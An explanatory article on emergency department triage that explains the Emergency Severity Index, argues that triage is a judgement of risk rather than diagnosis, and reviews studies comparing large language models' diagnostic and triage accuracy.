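# AI in emergency triage: agreement with acuity scales, and why triage is not diagnosis

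## What does emergency triage decide, and how does the Emergency Severity Index set a level?

Triage sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care, before anyone knows what is wrong with them. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse usually assigns each patient an acuity level, a category of urgency that on most scales runs from 1 to 5. The most urgent patients go straight to a treatment room, and the others wait in order of their level. Researchers now test whether AI systems can assign the same levels as nurses and physicians. Interpreting their results requires knowing what a level means and how a nurse chooses one.

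Emergency departments triage because patients arrive faster than staff can treat them. Americans made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook Fifth Edition* (2023). Crowding is an old problem, and it gets worse when admitted patients board in the emergency department because no ward bed is free. The association's position statement, *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025), gives crowding and boarding as reasons why triage staff need proper training, and sets a minimum of one year's emergency experience for the job.

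The nurse has the patient's own description of the complaint, answers to a few questions about history and medicines, and observations of the patient's skin colour, effort of breathing and alertness. The nurse also has the vital signs, which are heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation (how much oxygen the blood is carrying, as a percentage of what it could carry), but no laboratory results or scans. Under the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023), the whole assessment should generally take no more than two to five minutes. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a joint statement with the nurses' association, asks triage staff to limit their questions to those that help set priority, because routine screening questions delay care.

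### The Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), used at 94% of US emergency departments, runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998, when three-level scales still dominated in the United States. Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues (2020) describe its revisions in *Emergency Severity Index*. Two university hospitals adopted the scale in 1999 and five more hospitals in 2000, and feedback from their staff led to version 3 in 2001. In a later study of 571 level-2 patients at five hospitals, one in five received an immediate lifesaving intervention. The developers concluded that such patients belonged in level 1 and rewrote its criteria for version 4.

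The Emergency Nurses Association acquired the Emergency Severity Index in 2019 and released the fifth edition of the handbook in March 2023, which it announced in *ENA Updates Emergency Severity Index Resources to Improve Patient Triage* (2023). The association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) contains only small corrections, so the 2023 procedure still applies.

That procedure has four decision points, A to D, which the nurse takes in order. It fits on one page, but studies the association cites found only 59% accuracy in its use. In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman walks in and tells the nurse that the lower left side of her belly has hurt for two days and that she vomited this morning. The pain came on gradually, eases with paracetamol, and rates 5 out of 10. She no longer has periods, takes no regular medicines and has had no recent injury. Her skin is warm and dry.

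### Points A and B: danger

At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention immediately. If so, the patient is level 1 and triage is over. These interventions include help with breathing, an electric shock to the heart, large volumes of fluid or blood, and certain emergency drugs, such as adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction or naloxone for an opioid overdose. Tests do not qualify, however urgent, so needing an immediate head scan does not by itself make a stroke patient level 1 if their breathing and circulation are sound. Gilboy and colleagues put level 1 at roughly 1 to 3% of emergency patients. The woman with belly pain is alert, on her feet and breathing easily, so the nurse moves on.

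At point B, the nurse decides whether the presentation is high-risk, meaning that the patient could easily deteriorate or has symptoms of a condition that needs prompt treatment. A high-risk presentation puts the patient in level 2, as does new confusion, lethargy or disorientation. Severe pain or distress may do so too. The Emergency Nurses Association's examples of high-risk presentations include chest pain that might come from the heart, signs of a stroke, fever in a patient on chemotherapy, a possible ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) in a woman who is still stable, and suicidal intent. They also include a health worker with a needle-stick injury, who may feel well but needs to start preventive treatment against infection early.

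Pain needs more judgement than the other criteria. A score of 7 out of 10 or more requires the nurse to consider level 2, but not to assign it. Someone with an injured limb, good blood flow and intact nerves may truthfully report 10 out of 10 and can still wait, with ice, elevation and a painkiller. Someone with the same score from kidney stones or a sickle cell crisis should get level 2, because the pain comes from a disturbance of the whole body.

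For belly pain, the association also asks whether the patient is pregnant or has recently given birth, whether she has had a blow to the abdomen, and whether there are signs of poor circulation or sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. It also asks whether the pain is constant, was at its worst from the very start, or resists painkillers. The invented woman's answers are all no and her pain score is under 7, so she is not level 2 so far.

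### Point C: resources

The nurse considers resources only at this point. A resource in the ESI is a type of test or treatment that the patient is likely to need before staff can decide on discharge, admission or transfer. The nurse counts types rather than individual items, so a blood count and a urine test make one resource, while a blood count and a chest X-ray make two.

| Counts as a resource | Does not count |
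|---|---|
| Blood or urine tests in the laboratory | History and physical examination; tests done on the spot |
| Electrocardiogram (heart tracing), X-rays | |
| CT, MRI, ultrasound, angiography | |
| Intravenous fluids for hydration | An intravenous line with nothing running through it |
| Medicines into a vein or muscle, or through a nebuliser | Tablets, a tetanus injection, a repeat prescription |
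| A specialist's consultation | A phone call to the patient's own doctor |
| A simple procedure, such as stitches or a urinary catheter; a complex one, such as a procedure under sedation, counts as two | Dressings, wound checks, crutches, splints, slings |

No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3, so the nurse never needs to count past two. The woman will need blood and urine tests, which together count as one resource, and probably a CT scan, which makes two, so she is provisionally level 3. Fluids and an anti-sickness drug through a vein might bring the total to four, but that would not change her level.

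The count is a prediction that depends on what a department normally does. According to the association, a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department. But in a footnote to its example of a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat, it accepts two levels depending on local policy. The patient is level 4 where staff routinely take a throat culture and level 5 where they treat based on the history and examination alone.

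### Point D: vital signs

At point D, the nurse checks whether a patient is sicker than they look. The limits for an adult are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Children have different limits; a newborn's heart rate is a concern only above 190. Blood pressure has no numerical limit at point D, but nurses do consider it.

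The woman's heart rate is 88, her breathing rate 16 and her saturation 98%. Nothing exceeds a limit, and her final level is 3.

If her heart rate were instead 124 and everything else, including the tests she needs, were the same, the nurse would have to reassess her. The association recommends raising her to level 2 if the rate stays high. A fast heart rate could mean a spreading infection, fluid loss or bleeding, and the nurse can act on it without knowing which.

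A vital sign outside the limits prompts a second look but does not automatically change the level. In one of the association's worked cases, a 34-year-old with belly pain, vomiting and constipation has a heart rate of 102. That is just over the limit, and with everything else in range she stays at level 3. In another, a 72-year-old with advanced lung disease comes in with an infected cat bite. Her saturation of 91% is normal for her, and her lung disease could also seem to explain her fast breathing and heart rate. The association assigns level 2 because her steroid medicine may be masking the usual signs of a serious infection. Drugs can also hide a fast heart rate. If the invented woman had been taking a beta blocker, which slows the heart, her rate of 88 would have been less reassuring.

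Checking vital signs occasionally reveals a level 1 emergency. For example, an older patient who is awake and alert, and whose only complaint is dizziness, is level 1 if their heart rate is 32 or 180 beats per minute.

### Two judgements in one number

The Emergency Severity Index assigns levels 1 and 2 based on danger to the patient, and levels 3 to 5 mainly on predicted resource use, with vital signs as a safeguard. A one-level disagreement therefore means different things at different points on the scale. Two nurses who disagree over level 2 or level 3 disagree about whether the patient is at risk, but a disagreement over level 3 or level 4 may be about whether a doctor will order a scan.

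Wuerz and Eitel included the resource count because it helps direct patients who can safely wait to the right part of the department. Many hospitals send all level-4 and level-5 patients to a "fast track" for minor problems, so a mistake between 4 and 5 may change very little there. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that the levels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but the distances between them are not equal, and that an average of them means nothing.

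Until 2023, version 4 included a third criterion at point B, whether this was a patient who should not wait. Nurses could test their answer by asking whether the patient deserved the last open bed. The fifth edition dropped both questions because nurses in crowded departments had been matching levels to the available beds instead of the patient's condition. The association says level-2 patients should not wait but accepts that some now will, and it wants the level to reflect their risk regardless. It also says that pressing triage nurses to lower a level because the department is full is dangerous and not uncommon. Crowding influenced some of the levels in hospital records from before 2023, which affects studies that test models against those records, though nobody can say exactly how much.

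The association also judged that some of the older handbook's practice cases reinforced bias and handled abnormal vital signs badly, particularly in cases of possible sepsis or anxiety. This matters to anyone who uses those cases as test questions.

### Other scales

Outside the United States, other scales are common. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 article, lists the ESI and the Manchester, Australasian and Canadian systems as the most widely used, and reports no clear advantage of one over another. Studies of AI triage also use the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, which derives from the Canadian one, and FRENCH, a scale used in French hospitals.

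The ESI differs from the Manchester, Australasian and Canadian scales mainly in having no target times. Each level on the other three has a target for how soon the patient should see a physician. According to *Anexo 1 Outros estilos de triagem internacionais*, a Portuguese appendix on international triage systems, a level-3 patient should wait no more than 30 minutes on the Australasian and Canadian scales and no more than 60 on the Manchester scale. A "3" on one scale is therefore not interchangeable with a "3" on another. Australasian departments can check whether they meet their goal of starting assessment and treatment within 30 minutes for 75% of category-3 patients. An ESI department can compare its level-3 waits from month to month, but the scale doesn't define how long is too long.

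### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the case calls for, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Both are forms of mistriage, but they harm different people.

If the nurse leaves the woman with the heart rate of 124 at level 3, that is undertriage, and she may get worse in the waiting room. If the nurse gives level 2 to the same woman with a heart rate of 88, that is overtriage. She is not harmed and may get faster care, but she occupies a bed that another patient needs. Gilboy and colleagues describe overtriage as a use of scarce resources that leaves fewer open beds for people who may need immediate care. Proehl warns that a wrong level can delay treatment for both the patient who received it and other patients, possibly leading to deterioration or death. Overtriage is also harder to notice afterwards, because the delay it causes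 does not appear in the overtriaged patient's record. In a half-empty department, it may cause almost no delay.

Studies of AI triage count the same two errors. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to answer written questions. Researchers test an LLM by giving it a written description of a patient's case and asking for a triage level. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* did this once with the symptoms alone, as a member of the public might type them, and once with the initial clinical data that a clinician would have.

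## Why is triage a judgement of risk and not a diagnosis?

A doctor making a diagnosis asks what is most likely causing the symptoms, while a triage nurse asks how bad the problem could be if the patient waits. Both questions draw on much of the same medical knowledge, but the most likely cause can be minor even when the risk of waiting is high. The Emergency Nurses Association describes triage as a "proxy measure of physiologic stability and risk for deterioration". It is a proxy because the nurse has to estimate what will happen to the patient over the next few hours from what is visible now. *Making more nurses, one minute at a time* (2023), an article on a project to improve triage, gives the main aim as managing the risk of "undifferentiated" patients, whose illness nobody has yet identified.

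Suppose a 50-year-old man arrives with a burning pain behind his breastbone that began after a large meal. The most likely cause is heartburn, but a few of the people who describe that pain are having a heart attack, and the nurse cannot tell which ones by talking to them. Heartburn is a reasonable diagnosis, but the nurse cannot rely on it to decide whether he can safely sit in the waiting room for two hours.

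### How small a chance is enough?

The nurse can make two mistakes with this man. One is to make him wait when he is in danger, and the other is to hurry him to a bed when he could have waited. Let C_u be the cost of the first mistake (undertriage), C_o the cost of the second (overtriage), and p the probability that he is in danger. A correct decision costs nothing. Over many patients with the same p, the average loss from making them wait is p × C_u, and the average loss from hurrying them is (1 − p) × C_o. Hurrying is the better choice when

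(1 − p) × C_o < p × C_u

Adding p × C_o to both sides leaves C_o on the left and p × (C_o + C_u) on the right, so the nurse should hurry the patient when

p > C_o / (C_o + C_u)

Suppose wrongly making a patient wait is 50 times as bad as wrongly hurrying one, so C_u = 50 and C_o = 1. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. If the man has a 5% chance of a heart attack, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for waiting and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for hurrying. An urgent level is therefore right, even though the most probable diagnosis is harmless.

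These costs are illustrative. The ESI gives no such figures, and triage nurses don't do this calculation at the desk. Only the ratio of the costs matters, and it need not be exact. At a 5% chance of danger, hurrying is right whenever undertriage is more than 19 times as bad as overtriage. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a heart attack. If the 5% were instead the chance of a condition that delay makes only slightly worse, with C_u = 5, the threshold would be 17% and the patient should wait.

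A patient's risk also depends on what counts as danger. Death clearly does, but a night in intensive care or a permanently stiff finger might or might not. According to the Danish study *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?* (2022), there is no established consensus on what makes a patient truly urgent. Two nurses could therefore agree on the probability of every outcome and still choose different triage levels.

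Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, base their argument against unsupervised triage by LLMs on this imbalance of harms, describing safe triage as a series of decisions in which one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. An LLM is trained first to predict probable text, then to give answers that are more helpful and that people prefer. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that neither stage accounts for the harm of missing a dangerous condition. This is a reason to expect problems, but it does not prove that a model will ignore that harm when someone spells it out.

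### One disease, five levels

If each disease had a fixed triage level, the nurse could use a list instead of weighing probabilities. FitzGerald, Jelinek and colleagues (2010) call this the dictionary approach in *Emergency department triage revisited*. For instance, the list might put a heart attack at level 2 and a fractured forearm at level 3.

The dictionary fails because people with the same disease arrive in very different states. On the ESI, a broken forearm that has lost its blood supply is a high-risk injury and belongs in level 2. A simple break that needs an X-ray and a splint is level 4, since the splint does not count as a resource. Asthma can span the whole scale:

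| Level | The patient on arrival | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot breathe adequately without immediate help | Needs a lifesaving intervention |
| 2 | Wheezing, breathing fast, managing two or three words at a time | Could deteriorate quickly |
| 3 | Slight wheeze, normal vital signs, needs a nebuliser and a chest X-ray | Two resources |
| 4 | Slight wheeze, normal vital signs, needs only a nebuliser | One resource |
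| 5 | No symptoms, has lost an inhaler and wants a new prescription | No resources |

The lost inhaler is one of the Emergency Nurses Association's own examples of level 5. The other rows apply its criteria to asthma.

The developers of the Manchester scale considered basing it on diagnosis and decided against it. *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006), the scale's handbook, gives three reasons: a priority is more useful than a diagnosis for managing both the patient and the department, the encounter is too short for an accurate diagnosis, and the diagnosis does not reliably indicate the priority. Its example is a sprained ankle, which may cause severe pain, moderate pain or none, and the priority has to reflect the pain.

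They also spent considerable time looking for "sentinel diagnoses", which an auditor could use afterwards to check whether the nurse had chosen the right priority. They gave up because even a diagnosis made in hindsight did not accurately predict how urgent the patient had been on arrival. The group was reporting its experience and gave no figures, but this is a warning to anyone who plans to grade a triage system against final diagnoses.

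Unrelated conditions can also share a level. Level 2 includes a man with a suspected heart attack, a nurse with a needle-stick injury, a survivor of sexual assault, and a pregnant woman with a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) above 150 and no other symptoms. They share a level because delay could harm any of them, even though their conditions have no affected organ, cause or treatment in common.

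The severity of an illness does not determine its urgency either. FitzGerald and colleagues contrast a dislocated joint, which is urgent without necessarily being severe, with terminal cancer, which is severe without necessarily being urgent. A dislocated knee that cuts off circulation is very painful and may cause lasting damage, and putting it back in place quickly relieves both problems. But the department can do little in the next hour to change the course of terminal cancer. C_u in the threshold rule must therefore be the harm that waiting adds, which may be small even when the disease is fatal. A patient with terminal cancer can still become urgent if they are in severe pain, which is a reason for ESI level 2 because staff can relieve it.

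A patient's later course can also be a misleading guide to the right triage level. Someone unconscious from low blood sugar is level 1, but may go home the same day after treatment with glucose. The Emergency Nurses Association says the likelihood of going home does not affect a level 1 assignment.

Nurses at Ipswich Hospital in Queensland used an early triage scale, the forerunner of the Australasian one, to judge whether a doctor ought to see a patient within seconds, minutes, an hour, hours or days. The scale did not refer to disease. When the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine adopted it in 1994, the college replaced this wording with performance standards because it did not want to appear to condone waits of several days. FitzGerald and colleagues explain that "days" had meant only that the patient could wait that long without coming to harm.

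### Moving one patient up moves others down

A triage level affects other patients because it is a place in a queue, whereas diagnosing one patient with pneumonia has no effect on the next patient's diagnosis. Suppose ten patients are waiting and a doctor becomes free every 15 minutes, starting now. If the nurse moves the last patient to the front, that patient sees the doctor 135 minutes sooner and each of the other nine waits 15 minutes longer. The total waiting time stays the same, but more of it falls on people who should be able to bear it. FitzGerald and colleagues accordingly describe triage as deciding who will not be disadvantaged by a longer wait, as well as who needs attention now.

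The cost of overtriage, C_o, therefore falls mostly on other patients. It is small if all nine can safely wait, but the extra quarter of an hour may matter a great deal if one of them has an unrecognised serious infection. Sivanathan and colleagues, whose main concern is undertriage, also list crowding, unnecessary investigations and alarm fatigue (staff ceasing to respond to warnings because there are so many) among the harms of excessive caution. They write that a system which refers everyone has "replaced one indiscriminate rule with another". In triage, assigning every patient to level 2 would return the department to seeing people in order of arrival.

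Mackway-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that putting the most urgent patients first inevitably delayed the less urgent, who are the majority in most departments, and that triage went out of fashion in some places as a result. They blame a shortage of resources, not triage itself.

In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, an essay in the magazine *Science Politics*, Basu (2026) starts from the premise that any system with finite capacity has to sort patients, and that one that refused to would end up sorting by who came first or shouted loudest. Basu's model is Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, who treated the most dangerously wounded first "without regard to rank or distinction". Basu considers sorting legitimate only insofar as it tracks need, and worries that software may treat a patient's social identity, or ability to describe illness in words the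 system recognises, as evidence of need.

Suppose two women have the same chance of a heart attack, but one reports crushing pressure in her chest and the other says only that she feels "just off". If the software estimates p at 10% for the first and 1% for the second, then under the threshold rule the first gets a bed and the second waits. Basu also describes unequal errors in human triage, including those in an audit of more than five million visits, where Black patients were undertriaged about 19% more often than white patients. Software trained on such records could reproduce the pattern.

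Crowding complicates the rule. When beds are scarce, wrongly giving one away does more harm, so C_o goes up. If it rose from 1 to 5 while C_u stayed at 50, the threshold would rise from 2% to 9%, and the man with a 5% chance of a heart attack would have to wait. The Emergency Nurses Association tried to remove this effect from the ESI in 2023. Mackway-Jones and colleagues likewise separate a patient's clinical priority from the management of that patient, which can depend on staffing, the time of day and free beds. In terms of the rule, C_o stays fixed in both handbooks while the nurse chooses the level, and the scarcity of beds is left to a separate decision about who gets the next one. Otherwise the same patient would drop from level 2 to level 3 when the department got busy.

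### Deciding before the tests

The nurse has to estimate the danger before a blood test or scan can confirm it. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026), a study of prediction models, treats this as a decision under partial observability, meaning that the patient's true condition is hidden and staff must decide from the few signs available. It criticises most existing models for relying on laboratory results, repeated observations or notes written after triage, which staff may not have at the first assessment.

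Missing information can be a reason for concern. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to assume that a patient's confusion is new, and assign level 2, if nobody knows the patient's history. The patient may have had dementia for years, in which case the nurse has overestimated the urgency. The association prefers that mistake to leaving someone with a brain infection or dangerously low blood sugar in the waiting room.

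Sivanathan and colleagues use "reasoning from silence" to mean recognising that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked. In their example, a 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She leaves out that it peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, and that it began as she lifted a suitcase. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The tool does not ask about them and assigns her to routine follow-up. Given such a short history, a clinician would consider more possible causes, investigate more readily and ask further questions before deciding.

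A triage question is worth asking if the answer could change the patient's level. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of people who report a headache like hers have a haemorrhage. That is below the 2% threshold, so she waits, at an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Now suppose the nurse asks whether the pain peaked within seconds, that one patient in ten says yes, and that nine-tenths of the haemorrhages are in that group. The chance of a haemorrhage is then 9% for those who say yes and about 0.1% for those who say no. Hurrying the first group and letting the second wait cuts the average expected loss by more than two-thirds, to about 0.14, even though the nurse still has no diagnosis.

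On the ESI, the nurse may also assign a more urgent level if the patient's condition worsens before a bed is free, and must record what changed. The Emergency Nurses Association does not allow a change to a less urgent level, and nobody should change the level after a physician or advanced practitioner has seen the patient, whatever the tests show. The level therefore records the risk as it appeared before the medical assessment.

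A triage level can therefore be right even if the patient turns out not to have the feared disease. If the man with chest pain goes home with an antacid, level 2 was still correct, given his 5% risk. At that risk, 19 out of 20 men like him are not having a heart attack, and an auditor who judged each case by its final diagnosis could count all 19 as overtriage.

### The case for diagnosis

A strong argument against separating the two judgements so sharply is that nurses often recognise danger by recognising a disease. A headache that peaks within seconds is alarming only because of what can cause it. A needle-stick looks trivial unless the nurse knows about blood-borne infections and the drugs that prevent them. Many of the high-risk presentations on the ESI are suspected diseases, such as a stroke or an ectopic pregnancy. The regional triage system in *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission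 or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) requires nurses to recognise certain time-critical conditions, including heart attack and stroke. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* (2009) even calls triage a diagnostic test, although the test detects "true" urgency and not a disease.

A good diagnostician draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, rather than naming only the most likely one. A physician or a model might give the man with chest pain an 80% chance of heartburn, 12% of a strained muscle, 5% of a heart attack, 2% of a blood clot in the lung and 1% of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. If these figures are well calibrated, meaning that conditions given a 5% chance turn out to be present 5% of the time, the chance that he has something dangerous is the sum of the last three, or 8%.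 The nurse then only has to add up the dangerous entries and weigh the harm of each possible mistake, so a better diagnostician should also be better at triage.

*Axioms of Diagnostic Urgency* (Safari, Mohamed and He, 2026) proposes ranking the conditions on a differential by probability multiplied by urgency. Urgency depends on how bad the outcome is if doctors miss the condition, how permanent the damage would be, how much harm timely treatment prevents, and how quickly treatment loses its effect. Subarachnoid haemorrhage is rare but kills about 35% of patients, while tension headache is common and harmless. The haemorrhage would rank too low by probability alone and too high by urgency alone.

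They tested the urgency half of the formula, using scores they derived from published literature. Across 37 conditions, the scores had a correlation of 0.68 with deaths in one hospital's records, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In a larger set of 42 conditions, a randomly chosen emergency had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen less acute condition. However, they decided themselves which conditions counted as emergencies, and they say the framework has not yet been validated for clinical use.

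On this view, the gap between diagnosis and triage lies in the question asked and how errors are weighed. Sivanathan and colleagues oppose autonomous triage, but they also write that the gap is "not in medical knowledge". If that is right, part of the remedy may be to ask a model how likely a patient is to come to harm by waiting, instead of the most likely cause of the symptoms.

The argument depends on accurate probabilities, especially the smallest ones. If the physician had put the man's chance of a heart attack at 0.5% instead of 5%, and the clot and the tear at 0.5% each, heartburn would still be the most likely diagnosis, so a test that marks only the leading diagnosis would score the two lists the same. But the total risk of the three would be 1.5%, below the threshold, and he would go to the waiting room. Skill at naming the most likely disease is therefore weak evidence of skill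 at triage.

A list of diseases also gives too little information about how sick a patient is. Safari and colleagues' scheme assigns urgency to the condition, so an asthma patient who has lost an inhaler and one who can barely speak would get the same urgency score. The list would need separate entries for mild and life-threatening asthma, and choosing between them is most of what the triage nurse does. Some signs of danger, such as a very fast heart rate, also appear before anyone can name a cause.

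Hospital records can also make the most urgent conditions look safer than they are. When Safari and colleagues left treatability and time pressure out of their score, it matched death rates slightly better. They attribute this to staff treating the most time-critical conditions immediately, so that fewer of those patients die. One example is a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. It kills quickly if staff miss it, but its recorded mortality is relatively low because they usually catch it. A model that estimated danger from deaths alone could rank it well below where a triage nurse would.

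## Do models that diagnose well also triage well?

In tests so far, diagnostic skill has carried over only partly to triage, though it should carry over if a model's diagnoses come with accurate probabilities. Models that diagnose better tend to triage better, but two models with the same diagnostic score can differ widely in triage, and a model can name a dangerous disease correctly and still advise the patient to wait.

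### Diagnosis from a triage note

In a widely reported study of diagnosis, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues took a random sample of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all of whom were later admitted to a ward or intensive care. Two senior physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses for each patient from the information available at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and at admission. At triage this was little more than age, sex, main complaint, the nurse's note and the first vital signs.

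Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. They scored each list from 0 (nothing close to the right diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list), and Brodeur and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as a success. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so the grading involved a good deal of judgement.

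| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients, nine more than the better physician. Its lead was widest at this stage, when a triage nurse has to decide with the least information. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

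A separate experiment in the same paper comes closer to triage. Using 18 teaching cases and only the information from each patient's first presentation, it measured what share of the cannot-miss diagnoses a list included. These are conditions doctors must consider even when they are unlikely, because overlooking them could kill or maim. The model o1-preview, an early version of o1, included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior physicians or physicians in training. The middle half of its scores ran from 62% to 100%, so in about a quarter of cases it left out more than a third of the dangerous conditions.

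On the same teaching cases, o1-preview's written reasoning earned a perfect mark in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for the senior physicians. The cannot-miss comparison included only 18 cases, so it could have missed a real advantage of moderate size, but much the same cases were enough to show a large gap in written reasoning.

Brodeur and colleagues also tested how well o1-preview estimates probabilities, which the case for diagnosis-based triage depends on. On five primary care cases, they compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians and with reference values from the medical literature. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more. It clearly beat both GPT-4 and the clinicians at estimating the chance of heart disease after a test result. That is encouraging, but five primary care cases are weak evidence of how well it estimates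 the small probabilities of catastrophe that matter most in triage.

### Panthagani's reply

Some headlines announced that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, a physician training in emergency medicine, replied the next day in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), a post in the newsletter You Can Know Things. Her simplest objection is that both physicians in the comparison were specialists in internal medicine, so the study tested no emergency doctors. She notes that they trailed o1 at the two stages emergency doctors usually handle but matched it at admission, which is internists' work.

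That pattern fits her explanation, but everyone's score rose as the record became more complete, which may also have left less room for anyone to score much higher than the others. Only a comparison that included emergency physicians could distinguish between the two explanations.

Panthagani also argues that the task was the wrong one. An emergency doctor first wants to know whether the patient has something that could kill them, and chooses a short list of possible diagnoses with that in mind. For the man with burning chest pain, a doctor might fill all five places with a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, a collapsed lung and a ruptured oesophagus. If he turned out to have heartburn, the list would fail on the Boston scale, even though it was good for deciding how soon to see him. She would rather measure how often a model misses deadly diagnoses.

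This objection is weaker for the 76 Boston cases than for an ordinary waiting room, because all of those patients were ill enough to be admitted. Few can have had anything as minor as heartburn, so a list weighted towards serious disease would have lost few marks. But a model that suspected serious illness in everyone would also do well on these patients, and would overtriage a waiting room in which most people go home.

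Finally, she argues that o1 did none of the work of triage. It read what the emergency team had already gathered and written down, and did not decide which patient to see first, ask questions, examine anyone or order tests.

Brodeur and colleagues concede several of these points in their Science paper. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that decisions in emergency care often centre on triage, disposition (whether a patient goes home, to a ward or elsewhere) and immediate management rather than diagnostic accuracy. They also acknowledge that they tested only text and found no robust improvement on cannot-miss diagnoses. They identify the two physicians as internists in a figure caption, but do not list this among the study's limitations. They also do not report how many of the diagnoses o1 missed in the 76 patients were deadly, the number Panthagani asks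 for.

The paper's wording had already become more cautious before publication. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment" and reported very similar emergency results for 79 patients. The published version dropped the word "superhuman". Adam Rodman, a senior author, described the model as a second set of eyes in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He said the study showed that diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but did not show that using the model improves care.

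Diagnostic scores have risen since. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a *Science* study of the company's system MAI-DxO, which now has the leading result in diagnosis. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

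Choosing a good next question also helps in triage, as the case of the woman with the sudden headache showed. But MAI-DxO was scored on the diagnosis it reached after its questions and tests. The study did not test whether it could decide which of several patients should go first, or how long a patient could safely wait for a first test.

A model that scores well on the final diagnosis may also produce a weak list of alternatives, and the list matters more for triage. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases presented in steps, and scored the differential diagnosis separately from the final one. HealthDay's headline on the study described poor performance at differential diagnosis.

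### Both skills on the same cases

Comparing a diagnosis score from one study with a triage score from another is risky because the patients differ. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, avoided this by setting both tasks on the same 2,000 emergency records. They drew the records from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised hospital data. Models from Anthropic's Claude family predicted an ESI level, suitable medical specialties and the likely diagnoses. These are the results when the models also had the first vital signs:

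| Model | Exact ESI level | Exact, or one level too urgent | At least one correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.0% | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.7% | 74.6% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.4% | 82.4% | 82.1% |

The middle column counts ratings one level too urgent as correct, but a level-1 patient had to get level 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Sonnet by eight percentage points on that measure. The two tied on diagnosis, so a hospital choosing between them on diagnostic scores alone would have missed the difference in triage.

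The table doesn't show that triage is harder than diagnosis, or by how much, because its columns were scored differently. A model could offer several diagnoses and succeed if one matched, but it had only one attempt at the triage level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided whether the diagnoses matched. When pairs of clinicians checked a sample of its decisions, at least one clinician agreed with 96% of them, but both agreed with only 71%.

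Adding vital signs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exact triage accuracy by 2.2 points and its diagnostic score by only 0.1. One would expect this if vital signs carry more information about how sick patients are than about which disease they have. But the effect is small, and Gaber and colleagues took the symptoms from physicians' notes, which are usually written after triage and may already have reflected the vital signs. None of the models was good at identifying the most severe patients, but none confused them with the least severe. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a study of 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, similarly found that models chose the right clinic more reliably than the right severity.

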